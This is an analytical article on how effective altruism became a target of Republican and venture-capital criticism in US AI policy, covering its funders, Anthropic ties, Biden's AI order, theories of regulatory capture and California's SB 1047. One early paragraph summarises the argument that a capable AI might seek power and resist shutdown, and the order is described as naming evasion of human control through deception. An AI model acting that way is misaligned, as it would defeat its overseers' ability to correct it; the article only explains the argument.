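# The backlash against effective altruism in US AI policy, 2024 to 2026

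## Effective altruism, AI safety and federal policy before the backlash

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. It began as a way of comparing charities. By the early 2020s, many members saw advanced artificial intelligence as a threat to human survival, and some worked at AI companies, at research institutes or in Washington. From 2024, venture capitalists, Republican officials and allied media argued that these people had captured federal AI policy. They repeated this argument as the Trump administration made a series of decisions on model testing, chip exports, state AI laws and the AI company Anthropic. Judging the argument requires knowing who effective altruists are, who funds their work, and what federal policy was before the backlash.

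### From comparing charities to the long-run future

The news agency AFP, in an explainer published in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, traces the movement's roots to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In 1972 Singer argued that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives in distant countries, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 two financial professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, quit their jobs to found GiveWell, which estimates how much good a charity does per dollar. Until then, charity evaluation had focused on overheads and executive pay. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income.

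The case for this arithmetic is that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's own website. If that is right, a donor's choice of charity matters far more than the size of the gift. Effective altruists apply the same reasoning to causes and favour problems that are large, tractable and neglected, a test described in ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). They also try to count everyone's interests equally, wherever the person lives, and many extend this principle to animals.

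Some effective altruists extended their moral concern to people not yet born. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future, including from human extinction, is a leading moral priority. Its proponents argue that future people matter as much as present ones, that there may be vastly more of them, and that actions taken now can affect whether they live and how well. On this view, extinction would be far worse than any other disaster because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, told AFP that longtermism "came to play a very central role" in the movement.

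AI safety never became the whole of effective altruism. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it. He said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI. He has an interest in saying so, but he also conceded that AI safety now gets the most emphasis. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of the movement's members in which 70% of respondents leaned left, about 69% were men and the average age was 32.

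### Why AI came to look like a threat to survival

Effective altruists' concern with AI came largely from the rationalists, an online community that formed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He has warned since the 2000s that a machine far more intelligent than people could wipe them out. The two movements share many members.

The argument runs roughly as follows. Developers may one day build systems that outperform people at most intellectual tasks, including planning and persuasion. Nobody knows how to specify human values exactly, so the goals a system acquires in training may differ from the ones its developers intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a capable system would have reason to gather power and resist being switched off, even if it had no malice and its goal was only slightly wrong. If it succeeded, people might be unable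 to correct the mistake.

Each step is open to dispute, and the conclusion is a probability at best. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord gave rough personal estimates of the chance that various risks would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century, putting AI of this kind at about one in ten and nuclear war at one in a thousand. But under the movement's method, even a much smaller risk from AI would matter. With eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by a hundredth of one percentage point saves 800,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. So a person can reject longtermism and still think the problem deserves money. In the 2000s and 2010s, the problem also counted as neglected, because very few people worked on it.

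Critics also object most strongly to that arithmetic. In a leader that Hindustan Times carried as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, The Economist objected that nobody can estimate such quantities accurately, and that extinction is so terrible that even a tiny chance of it can outweigh the needs of people alive today. It also credited effective altruists with repeated success in predicting how fast AI would progress, and judged that they have a point about its dangers. Their estimates of the chance of extinction cannot be checked the way their forecasts of progress can.

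### The funders and the ties to AI companies

Most of the movement's money has come from a few technology fortunes. The largest belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky also helped to found and that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By mid-2025 it had directed more than $4 billion in grants to causes including global health and farm animal welfare. Part of its AI money paid for policy research and for staff in Washington. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to develop Skype, has for years supported research on risks to human survival.

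Sam Bankman-Fried was briefly effective altruism's most famous donor. He said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, a path the movement recommended to talented graduates in its early years. His cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. The collapse ended his giving and left the movement with a bad reputation that its opponents later used against it.

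All three men were early investors in Anthropic, which Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky once shared a home with Dario Amodei, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025 to help craft its safety strategy. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose part of the company's board. In early 2025 all three trustees had ties to the movement: a former managing director of GiveWell, the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported, and Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

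Money may soon flow the other way, because Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the combined pledge at $37.8 billion, based on the company's valuation at the time. That was nearly ten times the total Coefficient Giving had ever given. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, has received Coefficient Giving money. Nobody yet knows how much of the pledged money would go to EA causes.

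Dario Amodei says that he is not part of the movement. Anthropic says he does not identify as an effective altruist but has sympathy for some of the movement's tenets, according to an Axios item that ran as Ya Libnan's *AI's man of the moment* (2026). His sister told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," a remark repeated in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, told Wired that EA is "not a theme of the organization". Some effective altruists found these answers evasive, with reason, because Amodei was among the first fifty people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and once advised Open Philanthropy. His denial is credible as a statement about how he sees himself, but it leaves out a good deal about the company's origins.

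Effective altruism's connection to OpenAI is weaker. The Economist wrote that effective altruists "helped start" both companies, but OpenAI's best-known founders in 2015, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, came from the technology business. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant of $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was advising it and living in the same house as Karnofsky.

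The connection became notorious in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned within a week. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement, but a third, Adam D'Angelo, had no known ties to it. The board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it, but many people in Silicon Valley remembered the episode as an attempt by effective altruists to seize a company.

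### Effective altruists, safety researchers and companies that favour regulation

Effective altruism (EA) and AI safety research overlap but are distinct, though later critics often treated everyone who voiced concern about AI as one group. Effective altruists share a method of choosing causes, and many of them work on preventing malaria or ending the use of battery cages for hens. AI safety researchers study how to test AI systems, understand their inner workings and keep them under human control. Many came to the field through EA, but others did not, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work that underlies today's AI systems.

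Companies that favour some regulation are a separate case, because they sell the product being regulated. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. Listeners had reason to discount his testimony, since his company, OpenAI, could afford a licence. Six months later, directors with EA ties voted to remove him as chief executive.

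The groups sometimes acted together. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised it, had funding from Open Philanthropy. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Neither Altman nor Amodei signed that letter, and the leading companies continued training their systems. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics are effective altruists who think it should not be building such systems at all. The Economist made a similar complaint, noting that effective altruists have probably sped AI up by creating more laboratories and so more competition.

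### Federal policy by the end of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, on 30 October 2023. Its best-known provision used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the threshold was higher than the models then on the market had reached. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

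A developer training a model above the threshold had to report its training plans, its measures against theft of the model, and its safety test results to the government. It did not need a licence or any other approval to train or release the model. The order also required the Commerce Department to collect reports on very large computing clusters and to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers training powerful models.

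The order listed three dangers of such models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; powerful cyberattacks; and the evasion of human control through deception. Only the third is a distinctive concern of people who fear that AI will escape human control. National security officials had their own reasons to worry about weapons and hacking. Much of the rest of the order dealt with discrimination, workers, privacy, skilled immigration and the government's own use of AI, which were not distinctively effective altruist concerns.

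In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began requiring licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It said they would strengthen China's military. In November 2023 the department announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small office within its standards agency that would develop tests for advanced models and had no power to regulate.

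### Accelerationists, start-up investors and supporters of open models

Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good and that most restraints on it do harm. The best-known version, "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, spread on social media from 2022 under a name that mocks effective altruism. Like effective altruists, its supporters base their central argument on the number of lives at stake. If AI will cure diseases and make people richer, they argue, then every year of delay has victims, even though nobody can name them. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He listed "existential risk" among the ideas he called the enemy. Few effective altruists would deny the benefits of AI. Nolan and Forlini point out that many went to work at AI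 companies because they expected great good from the technology as well as great danger. They disagree with Andreessen about how likely the worst outcome is and whether slowing down would make it less likely.

Investors who back start-ups had a more practical objection, which was that reporting and testing cost roughly the same whether a company has fifty employees or fifty thousand, so the burden falls hardest on small companies. The executive order barely affected them, since a training run at its threshold of 10^26 operations cost on the order of $100 million. But computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover companies that nobody had in mind when the government set it.

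A developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, alter and run it. Meta did this with its Llama 2 model in July 2023. Many safety researchers considered the practice dangerous because a developer can't recall the weights after release or monitor how people use them. Supporters of open models, who included academics and small companies as well as Meta, thought open release would help prevent a handful of firms from controlling the technology. They feared that a rule holding developers responsible for every later use would end the practice. The executive order did not settle whether to restrict open models and asked the Commerce Department to study the question. In July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor open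 models for risks.

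## What the capture charge claims

Regulatory capture is the deliberate steering of public rules away from the public interest and towards a special interest. The capture charge is that effective altruists, or AI companies using their arguments, captured US AI policy. It has four versions, which differ in whom they blame and what evidence they need. Some critics blame companies that profit from fear, while others blame donors who placed their people in government. Some say that donors' money turned the public against AI, and others object to effective altruism as a creed.

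### Companies that profit from fear

The commercial version holds that large AI companies spread alarm about their own products to win rules that smaller rivals cannot meet. It draws on a model by the economist Bruce Yandle, who reviewed proposed regulations at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body he joined in 1976. He was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared that economists like him would succeed in abolishing them.

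In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this with laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competition. Lee adds in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest alone might not have been enough to pass a ban, so they needed the Baptists' moral case. The two groups did not have to meet or agree on anything else. Yandle later described his theory as "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

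Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists model to AI four months before he published his manifesto. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source software. He argued that the bootleggers win because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He wrote that reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but that the big banks co-opted the law and had since grown much larger. Their growth is weak evidence for his argument, because the law may not have caused it.

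Andreessen also changed Yandle's model so that the Baptists end up with nothing. In Yandle's story the bars do close on Sunday, so a law can enrich bootleggers and still achieve its purpose. Andreessen also counted researchers as probable bootleggers if universities, think tanks or activist groups pay them to warn about AI. Such researchers may have a stake in alarm, but so does anyone who studies a danger for a living, and their salaries are not evidence that the danger is imaginary. Andreessen conceded that attacking people's motives was not enough and that their arguments needed an answer.

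The commercial version of the charge depends on rich companies having a reason to want regulation. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies to Create Silicon Valley Favoring AI Policies* (2023) offered one from an unnamed "surveillance state insider". In his view, AI investors had realised that only the cost of computing power protected them from competitors, and that this cost kept falling. Customers could also build their own narrow tools, as a law firm might by training a model on its own letters. Companies that could not keep rivals out by technical means would then want the government to do it.

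Some critics outside the American right tell nearly the opposite story. AlgorithmWatch, in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argued that talk of extinction helped large companies avoid rules, because politicians and journalists found extinction easier to relate to than statistical bias. It compared the companies' chief executives to those of tobacco firms, but thought it more likely that each had seen the story's power than that they had secretly agreed on it. In both accounts large companies profit from fear, but a strict law that they had sought would be evidence for Andreessen's account and against AlgorithmWatch's.

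### A network of donors and staff

In the strongest form of the donor-and-staff version, a few wealthy people who sincerely feared AI paid to train others who shared the fear, then funded their posts in government and think tanks. When officials with little technical knowledge asked for advice, all the experts available to them took the risk for granted. This version does not require a greedy company or a dishonest person. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously, creating a "pipeline of talent" into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

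*DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article on the AI debate in Washington, quoted a researcher in AI and biosecurity who thought that sheer repetition had led policymakers to focus on existential risk, and that Washington had "skipped entirely over" the work of finding out whether there is a risk. The researcher spoke anonymously to avoid losing funding. One case doesn't show how common that fear was, but a donor who pays many of the experts in a field can discourage criticism without asking for silence.

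Some support for this version comes from the movement itself. In *lukeprog's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes. His list is evidence of influence, though he may overrate the work of people he knows. It would be evidence of capture only if the policies served the movement at the public's expense.

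### Manufactured distrust

David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump appointed as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the public-opinion version of the charge its best-known name. In a November 2025 post on X, he argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He cited a survey in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he blamed "propaganda money" for the difference.

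Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped the hundreds of university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs in what she calls the "AI existential risk ecosystem". She traced much of their money to four donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. She put the total at more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest source, and concluded that the movement was "a top down one" rather than a grassroots one.

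The total comes from adding $665 million that belonged to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that called for a pause in 2023, to earlier counts. In a post on X, which the link collection *Test Information Space* reproduces, Weiss-Blatt wrote that two summaries of public data came to $500 million and $883 million. Neither included the institute's money. Adding it gives about $1.17 billion or $1.55 billion, which she stated as $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

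The institute's money therefore makes up 57% of the lower total and 43% of the higher one. Nearly all of it came from one cryptocurrency gift that Buterin made in 2021, so the figure measures what the institute received, not what it spent on persuasion. Roytburg also describes the $1 billion as money to "study or mitigate" the risk, which would include technical research as well as advocacy. Although the total is a fair measure of how much a few donors cared about the problem, it doesn't reliably show how much was spent on propaganda.

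Even a small part of such a sum could have a large effect. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the videos on the advocacy group ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration on YouTube drew 1.6 million. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, makes a similar case about the press in *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*. It calculated that the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI, pays an average of more than $7,600 per article, with some grants as high as $20,000. The Dossier infers that this money buys frightening coverage. But a grant shows only who paid for an article, not whether the donor chose its conclusion or whether the article was wrong.

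Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about the dangers that the billionaires discuss. If he is right, the public's main fears differ from the one the donors paid to promote.

### A creed hostile to the nation

The ideological version objects to what effective altruists believe, whoever pays them. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* argues that they treat the ordinary preference for a daughter's smile over a stranger's as a defect of evolution, and give every sentient being, in every place and time, the same moral claim. The article's tagline made this a complaint about loyalty, calling effective altruism a movement that "asks americans to care less about america". The description of the ethics is broadly fair, but the charge of disloyalty does not follow from it. Someone can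 value all people equally and still think the world is safer if the United States leads in AI.

Other critics attack the movement's character. Andreessen called concern about AI risk an apocalypse cult whose members expect a sudden transformation of the world that only drastic action can change. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* makes the milder accusation that the movement won praise for supplying malaria nets and then promoted fear of AI.

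In September 2026, Shyam Sankar compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards, a reporter for the Spanish news agency EFE. Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the US military. Leninists believed that a vanguard party understood where history was heading and should therefore lead everyone else. Sankar argued that AI safety advocates claim the same special knowledge about humanity's probable future. In both cases, he wrote, an elaborate theory leads to the conclusion that a few enlightened people must restrict everyone else for their own good.

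The comparison points to a real difficulty, which is that outsiders cannot check an estimate of the chance of extinction. But regulators of aircraft and medicines also restrict people based on expert judgements about risk. Any resemblance to Leninism would have to lie in how advocates of AI safety seek power and whether they accept correction, neither of which is part of Sankar's argument.

### Zealots and cynics

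A sincere zealot wants a rule even if it costs his own company money, while a cynical monopolist wants it only if it costs his rivals more. Sacks has accused both kinds of people. A month before he blamed donors for public distrust, he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, answered that Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides disagree about the nature of the technology.

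Yandle's model allows one coalition to contain both sincere believers and people who profit, and a person can sincerely hold a belief that also benefits them financially. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried. He still calls the company's mission hypocritical, because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem while it continues to build AI. Other cases are harder to explain by profit. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July 2026 urging the White House to slow their own companies down. Many of them stood to become rich when those companies went public, so they would be taking a considerable risk with their own money, though a cynic could reply that a general slowdown would protect the leading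 companies' position.

The donor-and-staff version of the charge also fits badly with the public-opinion version. The Philadelphia Inquirer called the move into social video "a strategy shift" for advocates who had spent a decade on elite institutions. Funding for think tanks and government fellowships explains little about public opinion. Some critics who call effective altruists globalists also blame them for export controls that keep advanced chips from China, though people who did not care about American power would have little reason to support those controls.

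### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a standard of proof because they thought that scholars and commentators diagnosed capture too readily. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards a special interest;
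- show that the special interest intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Their definition refers to the regulated industry, but they accept that other groups can be captors, including activists who value safety more than the public does. Effective altruists could therefore count as captors.

Evidence of motive or benefit does not meet this standard. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law regulating railways, because the new commission could be made "of great use" to the railways. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture. Altman's suggestion to the Senate in 2023 that the government consider licensing powerful models is evidence of the same kind.

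The public interest is harder to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed. This works for chip exports, which the Commerce Department controls under a 2018 law, but Congress had passed no general law on frontier models when Biden signed his executive order. Another measure is what majorities of citizens repeatedly ask for. If most Americans want AI regulated, then regulation looks democratic, unless someone manufactured the demand. The public-opinion version of the capture charge, that the demand was manufactured, therefore helps the other critics.

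Capture can also weaken rules, a form that Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Andreessen and Sacks both come from venture capital, where lighter regulation can raise the value of investments, so the same test applies to their own campaign.

The best evidence for the commercial version of the capture charge would be documents showing that a large company sought a provision because it would hurt smaller rivals, if that provision was then adopted. Evidence that large companies lobbied against strict rules, or for exemptions for small developers, would count against it.

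A list of grants and jobs is not enough to establish the donor-and-staff version of the charge. That version would be stronger if donor-funded staff had written provisions that other officials would not have adopted, and weaker if officials with no ties to the movement wanted the same provisions for their own reasons, such as national security.

If donors manufactured distrust of AI, it should have risen after they spent the money, mainly among people who saw what it paid for. The distrust should also centre on extinction and loss of control, the dangers these donors stress. Similar distrust in places the money did not reach would point to other causes. One reason for doubt is Sacks's remark at Davos in January 2026 that optimism about AI is "a lot lower" in Western countries generally, which Bove (2026) reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*.

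The ideological version of the charge is the hardest to test because it concerns beliefs rather than actions. Its supporters would need to find decisions in which effective altruists gave up an American advantage out of concern for the world as a whole. Evidence that effective altruists backed policies that widen the American lead over China would weaken the charge. Calling the movement a "cult" would also require evidence that members obey their leaders and cannot dissent, but effective altruists argue openly about whether Anthropic should be building AI at all.

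## How the charge reached the Republican Party, 2023 to 2024

### Politico's reports and who used them

Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* on 13 October 2023, two and a half weeks before President Biden signed his executive order on AI. In it, Brendan Bordelon described how Open Philanthropy funded the salaries of AI fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He then wrote about the role of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that received Open Philanthropy grants, in drafting the order. Republican officials later cited these articles as their evidence.

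Most of the critics Bordelon quoted were academics or campaigners for open government, and the academics wanted more regulation of AI already in use. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the movement's fears "speculative science fiction". Raji also argued that if the government licensed advanced AI, only a few companies could comply, which would entrench them. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies but not start-ups.

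Several Black Democrats in Congress shared the academics' doubts. According to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Senator Cory Booker said he worried about existential dangers too, but that most Americans did not realise AI was already screening their job applications. Representative Valerie Foushee told a House hearing that such dangers should not take priority over bias, privacy and disinformation.

Blogs and conservative outlets then passed the story on. Naked Capitalism, a blog critical of Wall Street and Silicon Valley, complained that Bordelon's report was getting too little attention. The Daily Caller News Foundation retold the story, adding the label "left-wing" to Open Philanthropy. The New American, the magazine of the John Birch Society, repeated Raji's argument that licensing would entrench a few large companies. Her argument about monopoly also suited opponents of regulation, who could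 leave out her concern about bias.

The right had not yet settled on a view of effective altruists. In December 2023, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, defended them as "way ahead of the curve on AI". He thought the real distraction was the campaign against algorithmic bias, which he blamed on "woke" politics. That same month, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee jointly questioned a planned research grant to RAND from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that would house the AI Safety Institute. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that RAND's own staff had also begun to question its funding from Open Philanthropy.

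### What Altman's dismissal did to the movement's standing

Five weeks after Bordelon's first report, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, which gave investors a grievance of their own. OpenAI's employees had been preparing to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* points out that under OpenAI's charter, the directors owed their duty to "humanity" and not to investors. They could therefore wipe out much of that value without breaking a promise to investors.

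Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if OpenAI's board had carried out "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", it had "torched $80B of value" (Fortune, 2023). ("Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult accelerationists use for people who want to slow AI down.) Vinod Khosla, the first venture capitalist to invest in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" in *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made the same argument in *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*.

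Even Jaan Tallinn, one of the movement's main donors, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" (*The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy*, 2023). Investors concluded that companies should be left alone, though his remark could equally support binding law.

There is little evidence that effective altruism caused the dismissal. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* notes that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had left the board that March, which reduced the influence of business on the board and left Toner and McCauley with two of its three independent seats. This explains why they had so much influence, but not their motive. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's review, which found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. By then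 the story of an EA coup had spread among the investors who would soon fight AI bills.

### The first attacks on Biden's order

Conservative groups first objected to Biden's AI order on legal grounds unrelated to effective altruism. According to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), Biden's critics considered his use of emergency powers under the Defense Production Act a textbook case of executive overreach. On 26 January 2024 the foundation of Americans for Prosperity (2024), part of libertarian billionaire Charles Koch's political network, filed a complaint to obtain records on why the administration had invoked them. The opening statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing raised the same objection, that Congress had never authorised the government to regulate AI differently from other technologies.

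Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Politico that there was no national emergency on AI. Open Philanthropy money paid the salary of a fellow in his office. Rounds had also said that the thought of AI-assisted biological war kept him up at night, so he seems to have taken the movement's fears seriously while rejecting the order's legal basis.

Technology companies supplied the money and the lobbyists. In late 2023, Meta and IBM launched an alliance for open-source AI, and IBM's head of government affairs said that its supporters believed there was "a cabal to kill open-source AI". By the spring of 2024, Politico described a loose campaign that also included the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and Koch. Politico reported, as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35*, that they had spent tens of millions of dollars to block strict safety rules and turn lawmakers'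 attention to China.

The Center for AI Safety opposed that campaign and was one of two safety nonprofits that had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that each nonprofit spent close to $100,000 in the last quarter of that year. The two sums cover different periods and activities. The safety groups' donors spent far more on research and fellowships, but the companies had much more to spend on direct lobbying. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked out" even him, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent.

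### California's SB 1047

The first major fight over a bill took place in California, where many leading AI developers are based. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's order. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification cost more than $10 million and used a large amount of computing.

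The developer of a covered model would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan, and guard the model against theft, before training it;
- keep the ability to shut down every copy under its control;
- assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

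The bill defined a critical harm as mass deaths from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harm of similar gravity. The attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules. If the violation caused harm or imminent danger, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and proposed a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

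SB 1047 had three sponsors, as California calls outside groups that promote a bill: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk also supported it. The Washington Examiner's *Biden AI legacy could present next test for Trump and Musk* mentioned Musk's endorsement after he had allied himself with Trump. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes in July and got some of them. It then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it.

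Opponents said that the bill would crush start-ups, but hardly any start-up could spend $100 million on training one model. The cost threshold also meant that the law would not reach smaller companies as computing became cheaper. The more serious complaint was that many start-ups build on open models from larger companies, and would suffer if a company such as Meta stopped publishing them for fear of being sued.

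The argument was therefore mainly about open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up had money from Andreessen Horowitz, gave the same warning. Wiener amended the bill so that developers had no duty to shut down copies of a model outside their control. Anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model became responsible for the new version. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care that cheaper modifications would not enable a critical harm. Stripping the safeguards from an open model can cost very little, so this requirement could have forced a developer to withhold a sufficiently dangerous one, which supporters considered the bill's purpose.

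Opponents also used the sponsors' ties to effective altruism against the bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that it rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a few "delusional" think tanks. The Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. In July 2024 Pirate Wires reported that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and could have profited from a law requiring audits. Hendrycks gave up his stake. The conflict of interest was fair to report and more specific than the general complaint about the movement.

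The backgrounds of the other two sponsors do not support the claim that this was an EA bill. Economic Security California Action grew out of campaigns for a guaranteed income and against monopolies. A California teenager had founded Encode Justice in 2020 to fight the use of a biased algorithm in bail decisions. Both groups came from the same part of politics as the people who had criticised effective altruism in Politico.

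The legislature passed the bill by large majorities in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using a system in a high-risk setting, and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

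Newsom did not mention the sponsors or their donors when he explained his veto. Start-ups had complained that the bill would cover too many developers, but his main objection was that it left out models that might be dangerous. He also stressed that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so their opposition may have influenced him. Wiener introduced a narrower bill in 2025.

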